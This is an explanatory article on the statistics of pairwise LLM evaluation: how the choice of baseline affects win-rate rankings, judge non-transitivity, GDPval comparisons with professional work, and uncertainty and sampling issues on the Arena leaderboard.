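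WildBench, a benchmark with 1,024 prompts from real users, compares every model with three baselines, so both problems can be seen in the same data. A model that is level with the baseline scores zero on its reward scale. The table uses scores from *The Progress Illusion* to show the gap between two strong models and the gap between two weak ones against each baseline.

| Baseline | GPT-4o's lead over an earlier GPT-4 Turbo preview | Llama-2-7B's lead over Gemma-2B |
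|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (strong) | 5.9 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (middling) | 5.4 | 30.6 |
| Llama-2-70B (weak) | 1.2 | 33.6 |

The strong models have nearly the same win rate against the weak baseline. Using the strong baseline reduces the difference between the weak models' win rates by about two-fifths. Using Claude 3 Haiku as the baseline preserves most of both differences.

### Twenty-two baselines on the same prompts

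The March 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues is the largest test of how much the baseline matters. Each of five open-weight judge models compared every pair of 22 models on Arena-Hard v2's prompts. The researchers could therefore pick any of the 22 as the baseline, rank the models using only the comparisons with it, and compare the result with the same judge's all-pairs ranking.

They measure the closeness of two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With 231 pairs, each reversed pair lowers τ by a little under 0.01.

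With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, with a τ of 0.957 (5 reversed pairs). The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, with a τ of 0.818 (21 reversed pairs). These figures are from the paper's list of individual baselines. Its summary table gives 0.983 and 0.844 for the same judge, but the gap is the same. Baselines in the middle of the ranking gave the highest τ, and those at the two ends gave the lowest.

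The evidence is more consistent at the strong end of the curve than at the weak end. With all five judges, o3 was the worst baseline, whether the reference was the all-pairs ranking or Chatbot Arena's human ranking. Llama 4 Maverick, the paper's example of a weak baseline, was second-worst with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge but better than average with either of the GPT-OSS models. The best baseline also varied by judge, and Gemma 3 27B was below average when GPT-OSS 20B was the judge.

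The researchers got a similar curve from AlpacaEval's 805 instructions with 11 models. The two best baselines, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, each reversed one of the 55 model pairs. GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), AlpacaEval 2.0's official baseline, reversed six. Only Falcon 40B, a much weaker model, reversed more, with eleven.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge. The correlation with human rankings differed by 0.181 between the best and worst judges' all-pairs rankings, and by 0.181 to 0.305 between the best and worst baselines, depending on the judge. This comparison somewhat favours their conclusion, because the best and worst of 22 baselines will tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges.

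The all-pairs ranking is also an imperfect standard. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, its correlation with the human ranking was only 0.495. Six of the 22 single baselines produced rankings with a higher correlation, the highest being 0.581 for Qwen3 32B. The study is strong evidence about which baselines reproduce a judge's overall ranking, but weaker evidence about which ones reproduce people's preferences.

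### Informative prompts

The inverted U probably occurs because many models get the same verdict against a very strong or very weak baseline. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, no other model beat o3, so those prompts cannot show which of two models beats it more often.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure this with a baseline's informativeness. For each prompt, they take every pair of models and check whether the two received different verdicts against the baseline. With N prompts and M models,

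informativeness = (pairs with different verdicts, summed over all prompts) / (N × M(M − 1)/2)

Suppose models A, B and C face the same baseline on four prompts.

| Prompt | A | B | C | Pairs with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | win | win | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | win | win | loss | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | win | loss | loss | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | loss | loss | loss | 0 of 3 |

Four of the twelve combinations differ, so the informativeness is 33%. If a stronger baseline also beat A on prompt 3, only prompt 2 would distinguish any of the models, and the informativeness would fall to 17%.

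Across the 22 models in the study, informativeness ranged from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3-mini, which Arena-Hard's maintainers had picked as their baseline for the hard prompts. More informative baselines tended to produce better rankings, and informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation in τ.

The figure for o3 is as high as 45%, even though o3 was unbeaten on two-thirds of the prompts, because the judges used five grades. A slight loss and a clear loss count as different verdicts, as do a loss and a tie. With o3 as the baseline, a score that recorded only whether a model had won could show differences in at most about 17% of cases.

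### How many prompts the baselines require

To turn these shares into sample sizes, the researchers used a sign test. It checks whether one model did better than the other on significantly more than half of their informative prompts. If the stronger model does better on a share w of them, a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success needs

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5)]²

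informative prompts. Dividing by the baseline's informativeness gives the total.

| Stronger model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3-mini as baseline | Total with o3 as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are too few for the first row with any of the baselines, although a test that uses the size of each win would need somewhat fewer prompts. By the same formula, the benchmark would still detect a 55% edge about 69% of the time with o3-mini as the baseline and 58% of the time with o3.

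A 55% edge on informative prompts has a simple meaning under the Bradley-Terry model. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the stronger and the weaker model beat the baseline. If verdicts are plain wins and losses and are independent of one another, then

w = p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

The baseline's strength cancels out, so w is the chance that the stronger model would win a direct comparison. A w of 55% therefore corresponds to a gap of about 35 Elo points whichever baseline the evaluator uses. A bad baseline makes informative prompts rarer but doesn't change what the evaluator learns from each one.

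X and Y are 72 points apart, so w is about 60% and the evaluator needs about 153 informative prompts. Against a baseline that they beat 97% and 98% of the time, only about 5% of prompts would be informative, so the evaluator would need roughly 3,100 prompts in total.

Comparing the two models directly requires fewer judgments. If the judge always picks a winner, every prompt is informative, and 617 judgments are enough to detect a 55% win rate. With o3 as the baseline, the evaluator would need 1,372 judgments for each model, or 2,744 in total.

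Adding prompts did not make up for using the worst baseline, o3. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average single-baseline ranking matched the human ranking about as well as the all-pairs ranking did once there were around 600 prompts, but the o3 ranking still matched it much less closely. It is easier to avoid such a baseline, since a pilot with ten prompts was enough in the researchers' trials to identify the least informative ones. The researchers recommend publishing the baseline's informativeness with the results.

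### The best baseline depends on the models

Whether a baseline is middling depends on the models it is compared with. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that ranking a group of strong models requires a stronger baseline, which the evaluator has to keep adjusting as the group changes.

Xu, Gaur and colleagues took 55,000 published Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models and, for each of the ten most common models, built a ranking from only the votes that involved it. None of these rankings correlated above 0.6 with the official one. GPT-4 Turbo was the worst baseline overall, with a correlation of 0.40, but the best of the ten at ranking models in the top quarter.

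Some of the disagreement must be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo had the most votes of the ten models, 7,387, but that is only about 117 per opponent if they were evenly spread. Still, a shortage of votes is unlikely to explain its last place, since the other nine models had fewer.

The same researchers then used an AI judge on AlpacaEval to rank 46 models against each of 20 baselines, and the pattern was much weaker. The weakest baseline, ChatGLM2-6B, had the lowest correlation with the human ranking (0.67), and a mid-ranking model, Yi-34B-Chat, had the highest (0.79). The other 18 fell between 0.72 and 0.77. But within groups of similar models, baselines from the weakest quarter gave the smallest ranking errors. The researchers concluded that there was no clear rule for choosing a baseline.

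The two studies used different standards. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mainly compared each ranking with the same judge's all-pairs ranking, which isolates the effect of the baseline. In a comparison with a human ranking, the judge's disagreements with people also affect the result for every baseline, and can hide differences between baselines. Together, the results justify avoiding a baseline at either extreme, but they don't support fine distinctions among those in the middle.

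A baseline can also be too similar to a candidate. Xu, Gaur and colleagues note that if the two come from the same underlying model and differ only slightly in their training, their answers may be so alike that the judge cannot reliably choose between them. A win rate near 50% then provides little information in practice, although it would in theory.

### Judges whose preferences are not transitive

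Saturation can hide a difference between two models but cannot by itself reverse their order. If each model had a single strength score and the chance of winning always rose with it, every baseline would produce the same ranking given enough prompts. Rankings from different baselines can keep disagreeing as prompts are added only if the judge's preferences violate that assumption.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM judges' preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The test used AlpacaEval's instructions and four sets of three models. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when all three models were close in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23%, regardless of how close the models were in quality.

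Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among 20 models contained no cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but they did contain milder inconsistencies. As a contestant, GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Two equally strong models should do equally well against a third, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. It won 72%, a discrepancy of about 33 Elo points.

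The researchers then used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models held the same rank in all 20 rankings, and on average, two rankings placed 61% of the models in the same position.

These figures probably overstate the effect of non-transitive preferences. With 805 instructions, chance alone will reorder models that are nearly equal, and a model that moves up several places pushes down each one it passes. The four-point discrepancy with Claude 3 Opus is not much larger than chance could produce. Still, the inconsistent verdicts on individual instructions are well documented, and they are a reason to doubt small differences in rank even when a benchmark has thousands of prompts.

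The advice to choose a well-matched baseline has limits. A baseline close to the candidates gives the most informative verdicts, but GPT-4 Turbo was least consistent when judging closely matched models. Xu, Ruis and colleagues instead recommend tournaments, in which each model faces several opponents.

### Why evaluators still use fixed baselines

The main attraction of comparing models against a fixed baseline is its low cost. Adding a model to AlpacaEval takes less than three minutes and costs under $10, and the price doesn't rise as the leaderboard grows. The rankings are also fairly good if the baseline is reasonable. In the 22-model study, the average τ with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge was 0.90, so a typical baseline reversed about 11 of the 231 pairs.

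A team comparing a new training method with the one it replaces also has a natural baseline, the model trained with the old method. The two models are usually close enough in quality for the verdicts to be informative, and comparing them directly doesn't require assuming transitivity. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using such results to draw conclusions about any other pair of models.

Stored answers also let an evaluator compare scores from different years, as long as the prompts, judge and baseline stay the same. But a baseline needs replacing once the leading models far outperform it, and scores from before and after the change can't be compared directly. When AlpacaEval switched baselines, Vicuna-13B's win rate fell from 70% to 6%, although the model had not changed.

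An evaluator can connect the ratings on either side of such a break by comparing the new baseline directly with the old one and adding the gap to later ratings. The estimate of that gap is imprecise when the win rate is extreme. If the new baseline wins 99% of 500 prompts against the old one, the standard error is 78 Elo points, compared with about 18 if it wins 75%, so it is better to change baselines early, while the old one still wins a fair share of the time.

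## Win rates against human reference work

Some benchmarks compare each model's work with reference work done by people. The statistics are the same as with a model baseline, but a 50% win rate is easier to interpret because it means the judges consider the model about as good as the people who wrote the reference answers. When models win nearly every comparison, the baseline is harder to replace, because finding people who write better answers is harder than switching to a stronger model.

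### Summaries written by people

Language models passed a 50% win rate against human references early in summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained models on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then compared the models' summaries with those written by the posters. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that human judges preferred the model's summary 61% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 78 Elo points. The models' summaries of news articles were nearly as good as the human ones, without any extra training on news.

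Win rates against human work of similar quality can also show how models compare with each other. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports that summaries from its best method won 51% of comparisons with human summaries, and those from the strongest alternative won 44%. From these rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the best method would win 57% of direct comparisons with the alternative, and the measured rate was also 57%. The margins of error were five percentage points, so the exact match is partly luck, but both models were close enough to the human writers for the prediction to be useful.

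### How GDPval compares models with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to paid work, using 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and film editors. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each professional wrote a request based on their own work, attached any files it needed, and produced the deliverable. Other people then reviewed each task at least three times, and the professional revised it in response.

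In one task, the audio technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plot that shows every microphone, monitor and amplifier, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

The published scores come from 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Graders from the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. They could rate one deliverable as better than, worse than, or as good as another, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

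For each model, the researchers collected three deliverables per task and had three people grade each one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so scoring one model required about 2,000 hours of professional time.

Those 1,980 verdicts are less informative than their number suggests, because they cover only 220 tasks with one human deliverable each. For a model with a win rate near 50%, the standard error is between 1.1 percentage points, which assumes all the verdicts are independent, and 3.4 points, which assumes the nine verdicts on each task always agree.

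### How ties move the halfway mark

GDPval's headline score is the share of comparisons that a model wins or ties. Ties therefore count as full wins, so a model equal to the professionals scores above 50% if there are any ties. Suppose the two are equally good and graders call 10% of comparisons a tie. The model wins 45% and loses 45%, so its GDPval score is 55%. Under the usual convention, which counts a tie as half a win, its win rate would be 50%.

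The researchers' 2026 conference poster, also titled *GDPval*, nevertheless describes 50% as the parity line for wins plus ties. If there are any ties, a model that scores exactly 50% loses more often than it wins.

It isn't always clear whether a published win rate includes ties. The cost analysis by Patwardhan and colleagues defines the win rate as the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the human's, and lists 39.0% for GPT-5. The news site Aigazine gives GPT-5 38.8% for wins and ties together. Wins alone cannot exceed wins plus ties, so either one of the labels is wrong or the figures come from different sets of verdicts.

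### Scores from 2025 to 2026

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the original study, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. Scores then rose quickly. Aigazine reports OpenAI's results for two versions of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and ai-updates.pages.dev's *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. That appears to be the latest published score against the human deliverables.

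Converting these scores into rating gaps requires the share of ties, so the table shows the lead over the professionals under two assumptions about that share.

| Model | Wins or ties | Lead in Elo points with no ties | Lead in Elo points with 10% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | −79 | −117 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | −17 | −52 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 155 | 114 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 183 | 140 |
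| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 300 | 240 |

At GPT-5.5's score of 84.9%, a comparison still provides about half as much information as one between equally strong opponents, so GDPval was not saturated in April 2026. It was getting close, though, since a model 200 Elo points stronger would score about 95%.

The overall win rate on GDPval is an average over many authors and tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates differed widely between occupations and were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours. A model could reach parity (50%) overall by beating nearly every author in some occupations and losing to nearly every author in others.

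This parity is also limited to producing a specified document, which is only part of most jobs. Expert graders considered 89% of the 220 requests well specified. When the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### Why a stronger human is hard to find

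A score of 95% would show that a model usually beat the professional's work, but not by how much. Measuring the margin would require a stronger opponent.

Suppose OpenAI wanted new human deliverables that would lower a model's win rate from 95% to 75%. By the Elo formula, the new deliverables would have to be 321 points stronger than the present ones, which means beating them in about 86% of comparisons. People who could produce such work would be hard to find in all 44 occupations, since experienced, carefully selected people made the present deliverables. Redoing all 220 tasks would take about 1,480 hours and cost around $79,000 at median wages, and the next generation of models might soon win 95% again.

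Giving the professionals more time, or assigning each task to a team, would probably produce better deliverables. But a 50% win rate would then mean parity with a team, or with someone who had three weeks instead of a day, rather than with one professional working normally.

Patwardhan and colleagues propose replacing the human deliverables in GDPval with those of increasingly strong models, and so say that the benchmark has no upper limit. This would make comparisons informative again, but a 50% win rate would no longer mean parity with human work. An evaluator who also wants to measure that parity needs to keep some comparisons with human deliverables.

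### From human opponents to other models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, already compares models with each other. Its version, GDPval-AA, dates from January 2026 and uses blind pairwise comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, as VentureBeat reported at the time. Models complete the 220 public tasks, and an AI judge compares two models' deliverables for the same task.

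Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an initial round of varied pairings, then one that favours pairings between models with similar ratings to get the most information from each comparison. Ties count as half a win for each side. The document does not explain why people's deliverables are no longer the opponents. The wiki article systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* attributes the adaptation to the cost and slowness of expert grading, which is plausible given the 2,000 hours per model. Access may also have mattered, because Patwardhan and colleagues describe OpenAI's public release as containing the requests and reference files, without mentioning the professionals' deliverables.

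In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a second version with human performance set at 1000 Elo points. Claude Fable 5 was rated 1818, Claude Opus 4.8 1638, and GPT-5.5 1531. By the Elo formula, these models would win 99.1%, 97.5% and 95.5% of comparisons with the professionals.

OpenAI's 84.9% result for GPT-5.5 implies a lead of at most 300 points, because it counts every tie as a win. Artificial Analysis put the lead at 531. Differences in agent software, model settings and judges may account for some of the gap. Human graders often disagree, which pulls win rates towards 50% and makes leads look smaller, while AI judges may share preferences that professionals don't have.

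The pairing method may also contribute. If version 2 favoured similarly rated opponents, as the current version does, the strongest models were rarely compared directly with human work. Their lead over people would then depend on a chain of comparisons through weaker models.

Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI and work, criticized the new version for its AI judges and its unclear human rating. The gap of more than 230 points between the two estimates for GPT-5.5 supports that criticism. The ratings may still rank models correctly, but they are a poor measure of how far ahead of professionals those models are.

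Version 2.1 no longer fixes the scale to human performance but to a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. The methodology announces this change but gives no reason for it. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* leaderboard in late November 2026, the top three models are rated 1866, 1857 and 1856, with margins of error of about 26 points, so their order is uncertain.

Comparisons with human work would separate the leading models even less well. Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 1866, 36 points above Claude Fable 5.2. By the ordinary Elo formula, it would win about 55% of their direct comparisons. If Fable 5.2 beat a human opponent 95% of the time, Opus 5.5 would do so about 96% of the time, a difference of two tasks in 220.

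### Why models lose to professionals

A deliverable can lose because it is dangerous or only because its slides are ugly. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the graders' written explanations of why four models lost. For Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the most common reason was failure to follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files they did not provide, or ignored the data they were given. GPT-5 had the fewest problems following instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. All four models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

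Much of GPT-5's formatting trouble was easy to fix. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers wrote a general prompt that told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also told the model to check for correctness, so formatting may not explain the whole gain in win rate.

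To measure severity, the researchers had a second group of experts rate GPT-5's losing deliverables. The table shows these ratings, and its first figure is calculated from the others.

| Second expert's rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, but the human's work was better | about 48% |
| Bad and not fit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic if used, such as a wrong diagnosis | about 3% |
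| Better than the human's work after all | about 23% |

In nearly half the losses, therefore, GPT-5's deliverable was usable but worse than the human's, and the second expert would have reversed almost another quarter. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the rated deliverables were typical of those losses, about 18% of all its deliverables were unusable, including about 2% that would have been catastrophic.

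These proportions may not hold for newer models, because training that fixes formatting removes mild losses and could leave a larger share of serious ones. Two models that each lose 11 of 220 comparisons would both score 95%, even if one lost because of cramped slides and the other because of several wrong diagnoses.

Checking severity takes less work as win rates rise, since a second expert would have only 11 deliverables to review, compared with about 134 for a model with GPT-5's record. But a review of losses misses serious errors in deliverables that won, because a grader may overlook an error or prefer a flawed deliverable when the human's was worse. To estimate how often a model makes serious errors, the evaluator would also have to check a sample of its wins.

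### Reference answers as answer keys

A human answer can also serve as the judge's answer key. Artificial Analysis uses human answers this way in AA-AnalystAgent, a test with 80 quantitative questions about spreadsheets and documents. A person writes the reference answer to each question, and the company validates it independently. An AI judge marks the model's answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference, but a numerical check can overrule the judge when the two values clearly match.

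When the reference is an answer key, the model is not competing with the person who wrote it. A more skilled analyst would not make the test harder, because if the right answer is 4.2%, they would also write 4.2%. When models approach 100%, the evaluator needs harder questions. A mistake in the key causes the judge to mark correct answers wrong, whereas one in a GDPval deliverable makes the professional easier to beat.

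Answer keys work less well when many answers could be good. Researchers often scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a human reference, so a summary that improves on the reference can lose marks for using different words. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* calls both the reference summaries and ROUGE rough proxies for quality, and its models did better with human judges when trained on preferences.

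An evaluator can combine the two approaches by showing the judge a reference answer while it compares two models. The reference may help the judge notice mistakes, but the win rate still compares only the two models, so it can saturate if one is much stronger.

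## Arena leaderboards

An arena compares models with each other rather than with one fixed opponent. It adds new models as developers release them, so a strong model usually has opponents of similar strength. The best-known example is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

### How votes on many pairs become one scale

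In its basic form, Arena's Bradley-Terry fit adjusts the models' strengths until each model's number of wins matches what the formula predicts for the opponents it faced.

Arena leaderboards use chains of shared opponents to compare models that have never been paired directly. Suppose A wins 64% of its comparisons with B, and B wins 64% of its comparisons with C. Each result implies a lead of 100 Elo points, so A should be 200 points ahead of C and win about 76% of the time. The leaderboard's fit combines many such chains. Each link adds error. With 1,000 votes per link, the standard error of the estimated lead is about 11 points for one link and 16 for two.

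Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, which puts them in the range of chess ratings without changing any prediction. The table uses Arena's scores from mid-November 2026 and converts each gap into an expected win rate with the Elo formula.

| Model | Arena score | Predicted win rate for Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, the current leader | 1526 ± 10 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1445 ± 2 | 61% |
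| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 1288 ± 5 | 80% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1142 ± 7 | 90% |
| StableLM 7B, the lowest-ranked model | 953 ± 13 | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro led LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* in October 2025 and is now about 95th, yet the present leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, should beat it only 61% of the time. GPT-4 is 238 points behind the leader. Given both models' margins of error, the leader's predicted win rate against GPT-4 is between 79% and 81%, but that range covers only chance variation in the votes. Because Arena retires old models, the two have probably never been compared directly, and the prediction depends on a chain of opponents spanning more than three years.

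The way ties are counted can affect the gap between two models' ratings. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) reports that GPT-4 won 82% of the comparisons with Vicuna-13B in which the voter picked a winner, which implies a lead of 263 points. The two models are now 146 points apart, which implies a 70% win rate. Ties could explain the whole difference if they made up three-eighths of the comparisons, since counting each tie as half a win would lower the win rate from 82% to 70%. Changes in the prompts and in Arena's method, including its correction for style, may also have contributed.

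### Distant pairs and close pairs

Two problems can make an arena ranking uncertain. Votes between models of very different strength carry little information, as the p(1 − p) formula shows. Votes between closely matched models carry the most, but the gap is so small that detecting it takes thousands of votes. The table separates the two problems, using the same test as before (5% two-sided, 80% power) and assuming that every vote picks a winner.

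| True gap in Elo points | Stronger model's win rate | Votes needed to show which model is stronger | Standard error of the gap after 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | 11 points |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 11 points |
| 238 | 79.7% | 20 | 14 points |
| 573 | 96.4% | 6 | 30 points |

Six votes would usually be enough to show that Gemini 4 Carbon is better than StableLM 7B, but even a thousand would give only a rough estimate of the rating gap between them. For two models 10 points apart, a thousand votes would give an estimate almost three times as precise, but its standard error would still be larger than the gap.

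The highest-ranked models on Arena's leaderboard are hard to rank mainly because the gaps between them are small. The top 50 are within 55 points of each other, so the stronger model in any pair should win at most 58% of the time. A vote on such a pair provides at least 97% of the information that a vote on an evenly matched pair would. But the leader is only 7 points ahead of the second-placed model, and confirming that gap would take about 19,000 votes between the two. In the mid-November data, the leader had 4,273 votes in total.

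Arena (2026) bases its leaderboard for software and IT prompts on 3.1 million votes, and its top two models are one point apart. Confirming that lead would take nearly a million votes comparing the two directly.

### What a rank of first means

Arena publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. Two other models have intervals that reach above 1516, and neither interval lies entirely above 1536, so Gemini 4 Carbon's possible ranks are 1 to 3.

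The ranges of possible ranks are much wider further down the leaderboard, where scores are closer together. A model with a score of 1434 ± 10 is listed 109th but could be anywhere from 84th to 137th.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model on the October 2026 mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1 to 29. The top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each. A leaderboard for one subject uses only some of the votes, so its intervals are wider, while the leading models are still close together.

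First place is also uncertain on leaderboards for single languages. In December 2025, the top model on the French leaderboard of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had a score of 1503 ± 47 from 179 votes, and its rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 38. First place is more certain on Arena's multi-turn leaderboard, even though the leader has only 605 votes and a margin of ± 25. It could rank no lower than third because most of its rivals are far enough behind.

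Arena's rule is somewhat cautious. If two models each have a margin of error of 5 points, their intervals overlap until the models are 10 points apart, but the margin of error on the difference is only about 7 points. So a model with a range of 1 to 29 isn't necessarily equally likely to hold each rank, and some of the 28 others may be distinguishable from it.

### Easy prompts and ties

Many prompts cannot separate good models. If a visitor asks for the capital of Australia, two strong models will both answer correctly. Some voters will then record a tie, while others will pick the answer whose tone or layout they prefer.

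Arena also publishes a version of the text leaderboard without ties. About a quarter of the leading models' votes are ties, based on the difference in vote counts between that version and the main leaderboard. Leaving them out increases Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash from 29 points to 36, but the leader's margin of error also grows, from 10 points to 13, so the order is no more certain.

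Easy prompts weaken a comparison less when voters record ties than when they pick winners at random. Suppose the better of two models wins 60% of votes on hard prompts, and half of all prompts are too easy to separate the two. If voters record a tie on every easy prompt, the evaluator can set those votes aside and needs about 390 votes in total, ties included, to show which model is better. If voters pick a winner at random on easy prompts instead, the evaluator can't tell those votes from the others. The overall win rate is then 55%, and the test takes about 780 votes.

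The newer votes from ordinary chats include no ties. A user who sees no clear difference between two answers may skip the vote, which removes an uninformative comparison, or click at random, which adds noise. The Arena changelog reports that these chats contain longer and harder prompts than usual, with more coding, which should help distinguish the models. It also reports that the votes are biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company that produced the earlier turns of the chat. Arena estimates both biases as part of the fit and removes them from the scores.

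### When old models leave

Placing old and new models on one scale requires comparisons between them. Suppose one group of models has left the site and another has joined, and the only comparisons between the groups are 200 votes on a single pair of models. The standard error of the rating gap between the groups is then about 25 points, and more votes within each group would not reduce it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined model retirement as part of an audit of 2 million comparisons and 243 public models. It found that Arena had almost stopped sampling 205 models without announcing it, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Arena had retired about 80% of proprietary models, 88% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source models.

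Retiring models causes a further problem when the prompts change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model retired early keeps a score based mainly on the older mix of languages.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four models and two kinds of task. For example, Model B had a 90% chance of beating Model D on one task but only 20% on the other. The first 1,000 comparisons came mostly from the first task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. When they removed D halfway through, A and D finished lower, and B and C higher, than when all four models stayed. They chose win rates that change sharply between tasks, so the simulation shows how retirement could distort a ranking but not how much it has distorted Arena's.

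Real votes provide similar evidence. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that removing influential models from the data could change the order of many others.

### Uneven sampling

Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how often models appeared. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller developer, was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

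Uneven sampling can change the scores, not just their precision, when no single strength per model predicts every match-up. Suppose B and C are equal in a very large number of direct comparisons, but A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 50% with C. If 90% of A's comparisons are with B, A's overall win rate is 59%, which puts it about 63 points ahead of both. If 90% are with C, the lead is only about 7 points. Sargent and colleagues note that such differences can persist however many votes the platform collects.

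The usual correction gives more weight to votes on pairs that rarely meet. In the example, weighting B and C equally would put A's lead at 35 points under either sampling plan. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says this kind of reweighting keeps its scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. That claim is too strong for retired models, because there are no votes to reweight between a model released this year and one that left the site in 2024.

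Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has removed, as it promised in its reply, so retirements are at least easier to check.

### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is best known for its finding that companies privately test variants of their models on Arena before release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. A company that tests several variants and publishes only the best result benefits from luck as well as quality.

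To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. Arena is right about the noise, since two identical models with margins of error of about 21 points will differ by 12 points on average. But noise is enough to support the researchers' argument, because a company that always publishes the higher of two noisy scores will overstate its model's strength.

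The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena replied that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

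The estimates measure different things. Arena's covers only the gain from luck, but a company testing variants that really differ also gains by finding a better one, which Arena considers legitimate. Even 11 points would exceed the current 7-point gap between first and second place, so luck in private testing could decide who leads, at least for a while. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until they collect enough votes after release, but it still lets companies test several variants.

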